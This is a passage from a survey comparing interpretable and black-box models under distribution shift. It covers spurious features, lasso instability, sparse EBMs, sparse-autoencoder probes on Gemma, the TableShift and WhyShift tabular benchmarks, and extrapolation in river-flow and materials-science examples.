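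Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models can rely more on a spurious feature, which counts against black boxes. Holstege and colleagues use a simulation from this line of work that shows how this happens. It has 1,000 training cases in two classes, which a core feature separates almost perfectly. A spurious feature, on a scale five times as large, agrees with the class in 90% of training cases but only half of target cases. The remaining features, up to a few thousand, are noise.

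With few noise features, a classifier can get the 10% of examples that break the spurious pattern right only by using the core feature. With thousands, it can classify the other 90% by the spurious feature, which needs only a small weight because of its scale, and use the noise features to memorise the exceptions. Ordinary logistic regression did this and failed in the target. A tree with a single split would have been safe, because it would pick the core feature, which is right almost every time. The small model does better here and worse in the hospital example because in both it uses the strongest predictor in the source.

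Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. Whitening made the classifier nearly perfect in the target when there were fewer noise features than cases, and it still helped greatly when there were more. For these settings their theorem gives limiting weights of 0.97 on the core feature and, after allowing for its scale, 0.02 on the spurious one. Whitening can be applied without knowing what the shortcut is. It would not help the unpenalised hospital model, though, because that regression relies on S for its predictive value, whatever its units, and least squares makes the same predictions after any such transformation.

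### When two features are almost interchangeable

In the hospital example, the proxy is clearly the better predictor, so the sparse model picks it every time. When the features are nearly tied, the choice can depend on a few training cases. Suppose X₁ and S both carry noise of variance 0.5. Each alone has a source error of 0.33, and by symmetry a one-feature model picks each in half of all training samples. Its target error is 0.33 if it picks X₁ and 1.67 if it picks S. A model with both features gives each a weight of 0.4, whatever the sample, and has a target error of 0.68.

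The lucky and unlucky sparse models are equally accurate on source data, so no test on that data can tell them apart. An analyst who repeats the selection on random halves of the data would see it keep changing. This would show that the features are close substitutes, but not which one will fail. Even a selection that never changes may rely on a feature that will fail, as the first example shows.

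Xu and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for the lasso. They call an algorithm stable if removing one training case changes its loss on any case by only a small amount, which shrinks as the training set grows. They then construct a dataset on which the lasso is not stable.

1. Start with any table of features and its lasso weights, and add an exact copy of every column. Moving weight from a column to its copy changes neither the predictions nor the sum of absolute weights. Putting all the weight on the originals is therefore optimal, and so is putting it all on the copies.
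2. Add one case with outcome 0, zeros in the original columns and any values at all in the copies. Weights on the originals predict exactly 0 for this case, so they remain optimal.
3. Remove that case again. Weights on the copies are once more an optimal solution, and their prediction for the removed case may be as wrong as the method's predictions can ever be.

A single case among a million can therefore determine the choice between two solutions with very different predictions for that case. Ridge regression does not have this problem. Dividing a weight w equally between a column and its copy leaves the lasso penalty at |w| but halves the ridge penalty, from w² to w²/2. Ridge therefore always splits the weight evenly, and its instability shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training cases. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the result from the lasso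 to sparse methods in general.

The theorem describes a worst case. Real columns are rarely exact copies, and an analyst may never meet a case like the one added in the proof. Under distribution shift, however, such cases can become common. Two features that agree throughout the source but differ in some target cases act like the column and its copy, and each target case where they differ resembles the added case.

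### Additive models that use fewer curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan et al., 2020) compared dense and sparse versions of an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The ordinary, dense EBM grows a small tree on each feature in turn, so every feature can help explain the remaining error. The sparse "best-first" version always grows the next tree on the most informative feature. It puts most of its weight on a few features and little on any that a stronger, correlated feature can replace.

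A density score measures how evenly a model relies on its curves. It is computed by starting from the model's constant term, adding the curves back one at a time, most useful first, and recording how fast the test error falls. The score is near 0 if one curve accounts for almost all of the improvement and near 50 if the curves contribute equally. Averaged over ten datasets, it was 20.4 for the ordinary EBM and 16.2 for the best-first one. The two were almost equally accurate. Their average area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 86.6% and 86.2% respectively.

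The losses for separate groups differed more. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, for predicting high income in US census data and re-offending in the Broward County data.

| Task and group, as the dataset labels it | People | Ordinary EBM | Best-first EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: everyone | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | +5.3% |
| Income: White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | +5.2% |
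| Income: Indian/Eskimo | 311 | 0.204 | 0.219 | +7.1% |
| Income: Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | +19.1% |
| Re-offending: everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Re-offending: Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Re-offending: Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |

A feature that matters only to a rare group barely reduces overall error, so the greedy procedure is unlikely to select it. To check this, Chang and colleagues removed race from the ordinary EBM for income. The overall loss rose by 0.15%, while the loss for the group labelled Indian/Eskimo rose by 5.6%.

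The groups of 31 and 11 people are far too small to support a conclusion, and the last row shows the opposite pattern. The income figures are more reliable. None of these tests involves a shift, but they help estimate the effect of a change in group proportions. If the group labelled "Other" became common in the target and its losses stayed the same, the sparse model's disadvantage would grow from 0.014 towards 0.027 per person. Both models' average losses would still fall, because that group is the easiest in the table to predict.

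The sparse models were also harder to interpret in one respect. When predicting re-offending, the best-first EBM shows almost no effect of race or sex, while the ordinary EBM shows a clear one. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can carry the effect of race through correlated features such as postcode, so a reader who sees a flat curve for race may wrongly conclude that race plays no part. This weakens the idea that a sparse model's dependence on a proxy is easy to see, because the reader can see the proxy's curve but not what the proxy stands in for.

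Chang and colleagues also examined which models miss patterns in the data. In intensive-care records, a measure of oxygen uptake was often missing for healthier patients, and the gaps had been filled with the average, 332. The EBM's curve shows a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. A GAM built from smooth curves cannot change that sharply, so its curve is distorted between 300 and 600 and understates the risk there. The EBM's risk curve for blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The smooth GAM misses these dips, and so does FLAM, a GAM with a lasso-type penalty on jumps.

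Chang and colleagues count these patterns in favour of the EBM because it represents the source data more faithfully. But that faithfulness does not make the model robust to distribution shift. The drop at 332 is a shortcut that would fail at a hospital that measured every patient, and the dips would move if doctors changed their thresholds. A model too inflexible to learn the dips would be less affected by that change, though readers can at least find the dips in the EBM.

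Another of their experiments complicates the case against penalties. They trained several kinds of GAM on real features, used each trained model to generate new outcomes, and tested how well every method recovered the known curves. Each method's score, from 0 to 100, reflected its worst result across the generators. Averaged over six datasets, the best-first EBM scored 22.8 and the ordinary EBM 38.1. FLAM did best with 53.8, even though its density score was almost as low as the best-first EBM's. Greedy feature selection therefore seems to have done more harm here than sparsity itself.

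### Sparse classifiers on a language model's activations

Experiments on language models allow a more direct comparison under shift. A language model processing a text computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A linear probe is a logistic regression that uses one of these lists to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is grammatical. The probe gives a weight to each of several thousand numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, so nobody can interpret it.

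A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each list of another network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of many thousands. Many of these entries, called latents, respond to something a person can name. A probe that uses only a handful of latents is therefore a short formula over named concepts, although the networks that compute the latents remain black boxes. If a few meaningful features transfer better than many meaningless ones, the sparse probe should be more robust to distribution shift.

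Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on sparse autoencoder latents and ordinary probes on Google's Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks. They chose the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes in the source data. For eight of the tasks, they also had 300 shifted test examples. Three of these tasks changed the language of the text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used existing harder versions of the task. The ordinary probes did better overall on the shifted examples.

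The sparse probes failed mainly because latents that looked relevant did not transfer. To test whether spurious latents were also to blame, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance for three of the tasks. Dropping the doubtful ones recovered much less than the probes had lost. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the top latent was described as "mentions of living rooms". Alone, it reached an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on text translated into French (guessing gives 0.5). It was only a proxy for the concept in its label, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French translation.

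Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one task in more depth, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets that disguised both harmful and harmless requests in new ways. The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new data from the training distribution and above 0.999 on the shifted data. Sparse probes with about 20 latents matched it on the first but did distinctly worse on the second. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The researchers had expected the sparse probes to transfer better, since a dense probe has more room to pick up subtle spurious correlations.

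Part of the loss comes from what the autoencoder leaves out. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on the source data and 0.048 on the shifted data. The discarded detail was almost redundant on the source data but became important after the shift, like the twenty blood tests in the hospital example. At least for this task, this is the opposite of Hand's conjecture that coarse features outlast fine ones.

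The comparison favors the dense probe more than it appears to. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues found this by inspecting the latents, then cleaned the data for both kinds of probe. They presume that the dense probe would otherwise have learned such cues too. Their result shows that a dense probe transfers well after the known proxies are removed, but it may not do so with uncleaned data.

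They offer several explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmfulness may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The autoencoder may also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as genuine ones. This last possibility is the same problem as in the hospital example, and even a perfect dictionary would not then make a sparse probe favour the cause.

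Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, attribute most of sparse autoencoders' failure under distribution shift to the dictionary they learn. They simulated activations that mix more concepts than they have dimensions, and tested on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training. For example, concept 1 might appear with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed on the new combinations, and linear probes that were perfect on the source data could fail too. Keeping the autoencoder's dictionary but searching again for the best sparse combination for each case did not close the gap. The same search with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly.

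A sparse description can therefore survive a shift if it uses the right features, but training on source data did not find them. The true dictionary is available only in a simulation, but work on real models shows some signs of progress. On an ordinary probing benchmark for Gemma-2-2B, searching case by case with a learned dictionary beat a standard autoencoder on all eight datasets. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to shortcuts that the autoencoders learn, and adds masking during training to discourage them. Masking substantially improved the sparse probes on shifted data, but probes on the raw activations still did better.

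## Benchmarks with natural shifts in tabular data

A benchmark with natural shifts uses differences that already exist in ordinary records, whereas in the language-model experiments researchers designed the shifts, for example by translating a text or disguising a request. The benchmark's makers take a table with one row per person or event and pick a column that divides the rows into groups, such as the state, the school, the type of insurance or the year. They set some groups aside as the target and train every model on the others.

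They then split the source rows into three parts, using the first to train the models, the second (the validation set) to choose each model's settings, such as the number of trees or the strength of a penalty, and the third to measure accuracy in the source. They use the target rows only for the final test and not to choose settings, because an analyst about to deploy a model does not have the target outcomes. This rule is realistic, but it also excludes Friedman's recommended precaution of fitting the training data less closely than is best on the validation set when one expects drift.

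### TableShift

TableShift, which Gardner and colleagues released in 2023, was the first large benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data on health, finance, education, voting and social policy. In one task, models predict whether pupils at schools excluded from training will answer their next question correctly. Other tasks hold out regions when predicting income or voting, and insurance types when predicting death in intensive care. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods and tuned each with 100 trials per task.

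The best boosted ensemble lost 1.25 percentage points of accuracy when predicting income in other regions and 34.49 points when predicting answers at other schools. The median loss over the 15 tasks was about 5 points, and no method consistently beat boosted trees. Across all tasks and methods, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.81. Gardner and colleagues found that source accuracy and the size of the label shift together explained 99% of the variance in target accuracy. The boosted trees lost more than 10 points in exactly the four tasks with the largest label shift.

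Label shift alone can cause a large fall in accuracy. For example, a model might correctly classify 95% of cases with the common outcome and 50% of cases with the rare one. If the rare outcome makes up 20% of the source data, accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If it makes up half of the target data, accuracy drops to 72.5%, although the model's accuracy on each outcome has not changed. A three-line rule with the same two success rates would also lose 13.5 points.

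Some of the 19 methods use training objectives designed for robustness. These methods tended to have smaller gaps between source and target accuracy because they were less accurate on the source data. They were no more accurate on the target data.

The 19 methods in TableShift are all black boxes: boosted tree ensembles and neural networks, including neural networks with special training objectives. Methods with higher source accuracy tend to have higher target accuracy, but TableShift does not test whether a logistic regression or an EBM would follow the same trend.

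The 99% figure is also little help in choosing between two models for one task, because most of the fit could come from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the tasks' average target accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points, while the accuracies of the methods tried on any one task have a standard deviation of 1 point around its average. Differences between methods then make up 1/(144 + 1), or 0.7%, of the total variance. A formula that predicted every task's average correctly, but no differences between methods, would explain the other 99.3%.

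### Logistic regression beside tree ensembles

Two other studies did include a simple model. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, trained 17 kinds of model on eight datasets and measured accuracy separately in four groups, defined by pairs of attributes such as race and sex. A model with high accuracy in its worst group should remain accurate if that group becomes more common. Logistic regression was less accurate than LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, on all eight datasets, overall and in the worst group. On census income data, for example, it scored 81.5% overall and 78.5% in the worst group, against 82.7% and 79.8% for LightGBM.

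The comparison is less fair on the small datasets. The published figures are each method's best result across all settings tried, and Gardner and colleagues tried 12,544 settings for LightGBM but only eight for logistic regression. One dataset on German borrowers has 1,000 rows, a tenth of them used for testing, so LightGBM's reported lead of 90% to 82% is a difference of eight people. With default settings, LightGBM scored 75% on that dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, however, LightGBM beat logistic regression even with default settings, so extra tuning does not explain its lead on those three.

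A more basic limit of this study is that all four groups were in the training data. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that P(Y|X) differs little between demographic groups in such datasets and much more between places. Their benchmark, WhyShift, therefore mostly tests models on places left out of the training data. It compares 22 methods on predicting income, public health insurance, change of address, the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. From many possible pairs of source and target, they selected seven that represent different kinds of shift. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

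| Task, source → target | Main kind of shift | Logistic regression | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | concept | 80.5 → 73.2 | 81.2 → 71.4 |
| Same address, Mississippi → Hawaii | concept | 76.9 → 76.9 | 79.5 → 71.3 |
| Taxi rides, New York → Bogotá | concept | 83.6 → 73.7 | 86.4 → 72.7 |
| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | more concept | 83.2 → 66.3 | 85.7 → 70.0 |
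| Accidents, California → Oregon | more concept | 82.3 → 67.7 | 86.6 → 65.4 |
| Insurance in New York, 2010 → 2017 | more covariate | 75.3 → 66.7 | 79.1 → 71.8 |
| Income, mostly young → mostly old (artificial) | covariate | 92.4 → 81.5 | 93.0 → 82.4 |

LightGBM beats logistic regression in every source, but logistic regression beats LightGBM in four of the seven targets. In those four, it also beats the other two tree ensembles, XGBoost and random forests. The four include all three source-target pairs in which concept shift dominates. Lin and colleagues' equation predicts this pattern when less than half of the curved part of a relation carries over to the target.

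The largest of these wins, in Hawaii, is weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues tested the address models on 50 other states and territories, logistic regression averaged 72.7% whether it was trained in New York, California, Mississippi or Pennsylvania. Four models trained on different people would be unlikely to get the same average unless each predicted the more common outcome, that the person had not moved, for nearly everyone. In Hawaii, one of the robust neural networks scored 78.6% with no variation between runs, which suggests that it did the same. Predicting that nobody had moved would probably have beaten every tree ensemble there.

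Wang and colleagues also report the average over all available targets for each of 22 combinations of task and source. The next table shows the mean of these averages for each task, with falls in percentage points.

| Task | Sources | Logistic regression: target accuracy (fall) | LightGBM: target accuracy (fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 states | 76.5 (4.2) | 76.9 (4.7) |
| Public health insurance | 4 states | 74.6 (7.5) | 77.4 (7.5) |
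| Same address | 4 states | 72.7 (4.4) | 74.1 (5.4) |
| Accident severity | 4 states | 72.1 (16.7) | 82.2 (9.9) |
| Taxi rides | 2 cities | 72.7 (6.9) | 72.6 (14.1) |
| Insurance in later years | 2 states | 68.4 (10.2) | 71.4 (10.5) |
| Income, age mix altered | 2 mixes | 80.5 (12.7) | 81.7 (11.7) |

LightGBM has higher target accuracy than logistic regression in 20 of the 22 combinations, ties in one, and has lower accuracy in one, the taxi model trained in New York. Logistic regression's accuracy falls less in 12 combinations and more in 10, so these averages do not support the claim that either model loses less accuracy under shift. In most cases, LightGBM does better on the target because it starts from a higher source accuracy. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that tree ensembles in general may do well on the target simply because they fit the source better.

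Results vary widely around the averages. In the taxi data, LightGBM loses its entire lead after the shift. In the accident data, logistic regression does much worse after a shift, and its win in Oregon is atypical. When trained on Californian accidents, it is right only 45% of the time in its worst state, compared with 65% for LightGBM. As the example of y = x² showed, a straight-line formula can make large errors in a new place.

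This logistic regression also keeps every feature, including all 47 in the accident data. Like Hand's results on bank loans, these results are therefore better evidence about simplicity than about readability.

### How much of the fall is concept shift

To find out why accuracy fell, Wang and colleagues used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). For the kinds of cases that occur in both the source and target data, it compares the model's error under source outcomes with its error under target outcomes. Both calculations use the same features, so any difference comes from a change in P(Y|X), known as concept shift. For example, if a model's overall error rises from 10% to 22%, and its error on the shared kinds of cases rises from 10% to 19%, then concept shift accounts for 9 of the 12 percentage points, or 75% of the increase.

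By this measure, concept shift caused more than half of the drop in about 80% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than five points. In the seven main settings, with every available target included, the same was true of 87% of pairs that lost more than eight points. The exceptions were mostly in the accident data and the comparisons between years, where changes in the features mattered more.

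This seems to conflict with TableShift, where label shift went with large falls in performance and the measures of covariate and concept shift had no clear relation to those falls. Part of the disagreement arises because WhyShift divides every fall between P(X) and P(Y|X), with no separate category for label shift. When an outcome becomes more common, the risk for a given record usually rises too, as in the intensive-care example, so WhyShift counts much of a label shift as concept shift. The benchmarks also hold out different kinds of groups. TableShift's health insurance task, for instance, holds out people by disability status, which changes the share who have public insurance.

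Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause of one concept shift. They trained one income model on data from California and another on data from Puerto Rico, and fitted a shallow decision tree to predict where the two disagreed. The tree identified college-educated people in business and educational jobs. Such jobs often depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so they suspected that English proficiency affected pay. The dataset did not include English proficiency, but the underlying census survey did.

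Adding that one feature clearly improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods, but it made no significant difference for models transferred from California to South Dakota. The explanation fits Lin and colleagues' account of unrecorded factors, and the improvement depended on a tree that people could read. But that tree described a disagreement between two models, and the predictive models it helped improve included black boxes. The researchers also needed outcomes from Puerto Rico to build the tree.

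A little target data also helped in choosing settings. When Wang and colleagues chose them by accuracy in Puerto Rico instead of California, the tree ensembles did substantially better in Puerto Rico. Some of the accuracy that flexible models lose under shift therefore comes from settings that suit the source too closely, as Friedman's reply to Hand implies. A 2025 revision of the study, which extends the testbed to 45 methods, found that the choice of model class and settings affected performance more than the details of the robust objectives did. Those objectives did no better overall than ordinary training.

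### Interpretable models compared with each other

Logistic regression is only one interpretable model, and a rather rigid one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues compared a much wider range on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. They count 16 methods, nine for numerical outcomes and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, with some, such as EBMs, in both groups. They also tested linear models, trees, symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical expression) and IGANN (an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks).

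Their datasets have no natural divisions into source and target, so they created artificial ones. For yes-or-no outcomes, they changed the share of positive cases in the test set by a factor of up to two, so a dataset with 30% positive cases could have a test set with as many as 60%. For numerical outcomes, they sorted the cases by outcome, split them into quarters, and tested on each quarter in turn after training on the other three.

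In the numerical tasks, the ranking stayed mostly the same after the shift. Without a shift, EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression with a lasso penalty. After the shift, EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN were still the best three, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking. The plain lasso ranked near the bottom without a shift but was more robust, and Billa and colleagues advise analysts who need stability on unfamiliar data to consider it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the rankings overlapped too much to separate most of the methods, with or without a shift.

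These results only partly support the idea that more restricted models are safer. The lasso's gain and polynomial regression's loss fit it well, since the two models differ mainly in the squares and products that polynomial regression adds. But the EBM still performed best despite being far more flexible than the lasso, and decision trees lost ground even though Billa and colleagues limited them to six levels.

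Splitting the data by outcome may explain part of the trees' loss. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf, so it can never predict a value above the highest outcome in its training data. When the test set is the top quarter of outcomes, every true value is at least that high. Removing cases by their outcome also distorts the relation that the models learn. If an analyst drops the most expensive quarter of house sales, the large houses that remain are those that sold cheaply, and the fitted effect of size is too small. Few real shifts work like this. A bank that moves to a new region still meets some borrowers whose outcomes fall within the range it has seen before.

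Billa and colleagues included no black-box model, so their study cannot show whether an EBM's performance falls less than a boosted ensemble's. WhyShift and the 2022 study of subgroups include boosted ensembles but no EBM. None of these benchmarks compares a good additive model with a good black box under natural shifts, the comparison that would bear most directly on the dispute.

### Later years and pre-trained networks

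In business, the most common shift is change over time. A company trains a model on last year's customers and applies it to this year's, but a random split puts customers from both years into the training set, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles changes from one year to the next. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes TabReD, a benchmark by Rubachev and colleagues that splits its data by date instead. They argue that all tabular data have a time dimension, and they recommend splits by date especially for industrial tables, which tend to have many features and visible timestamps.

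The 2025 paper covers deep networks and does not address readability, but it cites evidence that combining several models into an ensemble helps under shift, which favors black boxes.

In a small direct comparison over time in WhyShift, Wang and colleagues trained models on data from 2010 to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them on data from 2014, 2017 and 2021. In New York, logistic regression fell by 7.8 points to an average of 68.5%, and LightGBM by 7.6 points to 72.1%. In California, they fell by 12.6 and 13.3 points respectively, and LightGBM again stayed ahead. The finer patterns that LightGBM learned from the 2010 data may have weakened over the eleven years, but not enough to cancel their benefit.

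Since then, a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has come to rival boosted trees in accuracy. It is a neural network pre-trained on a large number of tables. Given a new table of cases with known outcomes, it predicts outcomes for further cases, often without any change to its weights. These models are even harder to interpret than boosted trees, because each prediction depends on both the network's weights and the whole table of cases with known outcomes. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts one such model, TabPFN, to shifts over time.

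*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models under distribution shift, including four versions of TabPFN. Earlier studies had found a relation between source and target accuracy in older tabular models, and it held for these nine as well. The best performers needed more memory and computing power than standard deployment systems provide, so some organisations may stay with smaller models regardless of the evidence on robustness. The study extends TableShift's finding to newer models but shares its limitation, because all nine are black boxes.

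### Whether better source accuracy has to carry over

The trend depends partly on which tasks benchmark makers choose, so an analyst cannot assume it is general enough to pick the model that is most accurate on the source data and ignore readability.

TableShift included a task only if well-tuned boosted trees or similar strong models lost significant accuracy under the shift. This rule would bias a comparison of how much accuracy different models lose, though it does not force source and target accuracy to rise together. The benchmark could include a task on which boosted trees lost much accuracy and logistic regression lost little, but not a task with the opposite result. Anyone who adds interpretable models to TableShift and finds that they lose less accuracy than black-box models will have to allow for this bias.

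A second kind of selection comes from the data. Testing one model in two places requires the same columns in both, recorded in the same way. The American Community Survey, the census source behind many of these tasks, meets this condition because its questions are the same everywhere. Schooling and hours worked also help predict income for much the same reasons in most states. In such data, a pattern that a flexible model finds in one state has a good chance of holding in another, so more than half of the curve often carries over.

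Data like these contain few features like the urgency score in the hospital example, which staff at the target hospital assigned by a different rule. The medical tasks in TableShift seldom test for such a change because they divide patients by characteristics such as insurance type, admission route or length of stay rather than by hospital. WhyShift has no medical data, a gap that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Scientists sometimes set a harder test by holding out a cluster of unusual cases. Other researchers have trained models only on features they believe to be causes of the outcome.

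Within WhyShift, the relation between source and target accuracy became less consistent as concept shift grew stronger, and the ranking of methods varied between target states for the same task and source. In the Oregon accident data, LightGBM went from 4.3 points ahead of logistic regression to 2.3 points behind. Source accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide when a model moves between places that record the same facts in the same way, but a much poorer one when a column's meaning may change. In that case, a reader who knows how people filled in the column might have something to add.

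## Tests outside the range of the training data

Benchmarks like WhyShift mainly test models on familiar kinds of cases, because most people in one American state resemble somebody in another. Scientists and engineers often need predictions for unfamiliar cases, such as a new alloy or a flood bigger than any on record. Statisticians call predicting such cases extrapolation, as opposed to interpolation between known cases.

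*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) adopts the definition that a model extrapolates when a new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region containing all training cases and their weighted averages. Suppose a clinic's patients are aged 25 to 60, but its Hispanic patients are all aged 30 to 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 then lies outside the hull, even though the data contain many 50-year-olds and many Hispanic patients. Such gaps become more common as features are added. Yousefzadeh and Cao found a considerable share of test cases outside the hull in several standard datasets, including one with 23 features and more than a million cases. Ordinary tests on held-out data therefore already involve some extrapolation, and harder tests differ in how far they extrapolate.

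An additive model needs no data on the combination of age and ethnicity to make a prediction. It adds its term for ethnicity to the value of its age curve at 50, which it learned from other patients. The prediction is right if the two effects are additive, but the clinic cannot confirm this at that age from its data.

### What each type of model does past the edge of its data

Suppose a gauge on a small river has recorded the flow on days with 0 to 10 cm of rain, with all amounts equally common. Each of the first 5 centimetres adds 1 unit to the flow. By then the ground is saturated, and each further centimetre adds 3 units, so 10 cm of rain produces a flow of 20 units. An analyst wants to predict the flow after 15 cm.

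The best straight line through these records is 2 × rain − 2.5. It continues past the data and predicts 27.5.

A tree ensemble predicts the same value for all days with more rain than its highest cut-off, because each tree puts those days in the same leaf. If that cut-off is 9 cm and the training days above it, with 9 to 10 cm of rain, average 18.5, the ensemble predicts 18.5 for those days and also for days with 15 cm or 50 cm.

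Many neural networks consist of units that output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Their sum is a series of connected straight segments that keeps its final slope after the last bend. If the network fits the records perfectly and has no bends beyond them, it predicts 20 + 5 × 3 = 35.

Outside the training range, a GAM's predictions depend on the rule its software applies at the ends of each curve. An EBM builds its curves from trees, so its prediction stays flat at about 18.5. A GAM made of natural splines, smooth curves that become straight at both ends, continues at its last slope and predicts about 35.

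The table shows how far each prediction is from the truth in three possible cases.

| What the river does beyond 10 cm | True flow at 15 cm | Error of straight line | Error of tree ensemble or EBM | Error of network or spline GAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising at the same rate | 35 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Keeps rising half as fast | 27.5 | 0 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Levels off, because water spills onto a flood plain | 20 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

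Each prediction is the best in one row. Tests on the records up to 10 cm cannot distinguish the three rows, but someone who knew about the flood plain could. The EBM fails in the same rows as the tree ensemble, and the spline GAM in the same rows as the network, so readability does not determine which models fail. Readability does help an analyst with outside knowledge, who can plot the EBM's curve, see that it goes flat at 10 cm, and replace the flat end with a rising one.

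For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression can make overconfident predictions outside the range of the training data because it extends the log-odds in a straight line. If the predicted risk is 50% at the edge of the data and the log-odds rise by 0.4 per unit, the model predicts a risk of 98% ten units further on. A tree ensemble would still predict about 50%.

### Held-out clusters in materials science

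*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of interpretable and black-box models outside the training range. It uses nine scientific datasets of 158 to 4,175 cases. Six concern materials and molecules, with outcomes such as melting temperature and concrete strength. The other three concern fish weight, airfoil noise and the number of rings in abalone shells, which indicates age.

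Muckley and colleagues used an algorithm to sort each dataset into 3 to 10 clusters of cases with similar features. They then assigned whole clusters at random to training, validation and test sets, so that the test cases came from a region the models had not been trained on. They did this ten times per dataset and also made ten ordinary random splits. Unlike Billa and colleagues, who held out quarters of the data by outcome, they grouped cases by their features, so a tree ensemble's training data could still have covered the range of outcomes in the test set.

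The interpretable model was a straight line in a single engineered feature. To find the feature, a program raised the original columns to various powers or took their logarithms, multiplied two to five of the results together, and repeated this 500,000 times. It kept the product that correlated best with the outcome in the validation set. One such feature for the strength of concrete was

(cement^½ × age in days^¼) / (fine aggregate^½ × water^1.5).

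It accounts for 67% of the variance in strength over the whole dataset, compared with 24% for the best original column. The black boxes were a random forest and a neural network.

The error score is the typical prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes. Predicting the test set's average every time would give a score of 1.

| Test | Linear model, median error | Black boxes, median error | Comparisons the linear model won |
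|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The linear model's error was about twice that of the black boxes within the range of the data and only 5% higher outside it. It therefore lost less accuracy, but the black boxes were still more accurate in about 60% of the comparisons in the new clusters. Neither type of model predicted those clusters well. At the median errors, the share of variance explained fell from 55% within the range to 34% outside it for the linear model, and from 89% to 41% for the black boxes.

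The results also differ greatly between datasets. The linear model almost always performed best in the new clusters when predicting the weight of fish and the heat capacity of molecules. In both cases the search had found a feature that correlated very strongly with the outcome. A fish's weight depends on its dimensions in much the same way whatever its size, so a product of powers has a good chance of holding for larger fish.

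The design favours the linear model in two ways. The black boxes received only the original columns, without the engineered feature. The program also chose that feature using outcomes from the validation cluster, so the linear method drew on outcomes from two regions while the black boxes learned from one. This second advantage matters little with random splits, where the validation cases resemble the training cases, but with held-out clusters it means that the program chose a feature already known to work somewhere outside the training region.

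Muckley and colleagues also gave the black-box models the engineered feature along with the original columns. In most cases this improved their predictions in new clusters or left them unchanged. The linear model then matched the best black-box version in four of the nine datasets. Part of the linear model's performance therefore came from the feature, which any model can use.

The black boxes also used their software's default settings, with 100 trees of unlimited depth in the forest and one layer of 100 units in the network. Muckley and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning tends to improve interpolation and may harm extrapolation. That is true of tuning on cases like the training data, but they could have tuned the black boxes on a separate cluster they had available, much as Wang and colleagues did with data from Puerto Rico. The researchers also deleted rows with extremely unusual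 values before splitting the data, which made the test milder for every model.

Some of the formulas may also be hard to interpret. One feature for melting temperature divides by the fourth root of a space group number, which is a catalogue number for a type of crystal symmetry. Anyone can do the calculation, but the fourth root of such a number has no physical meaning, so in Lipton's terms the model is simulatable but not decomposable. A chemist could not judge from the formula whether it would hold for a new class of compounds.

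### Floods larger than any in training

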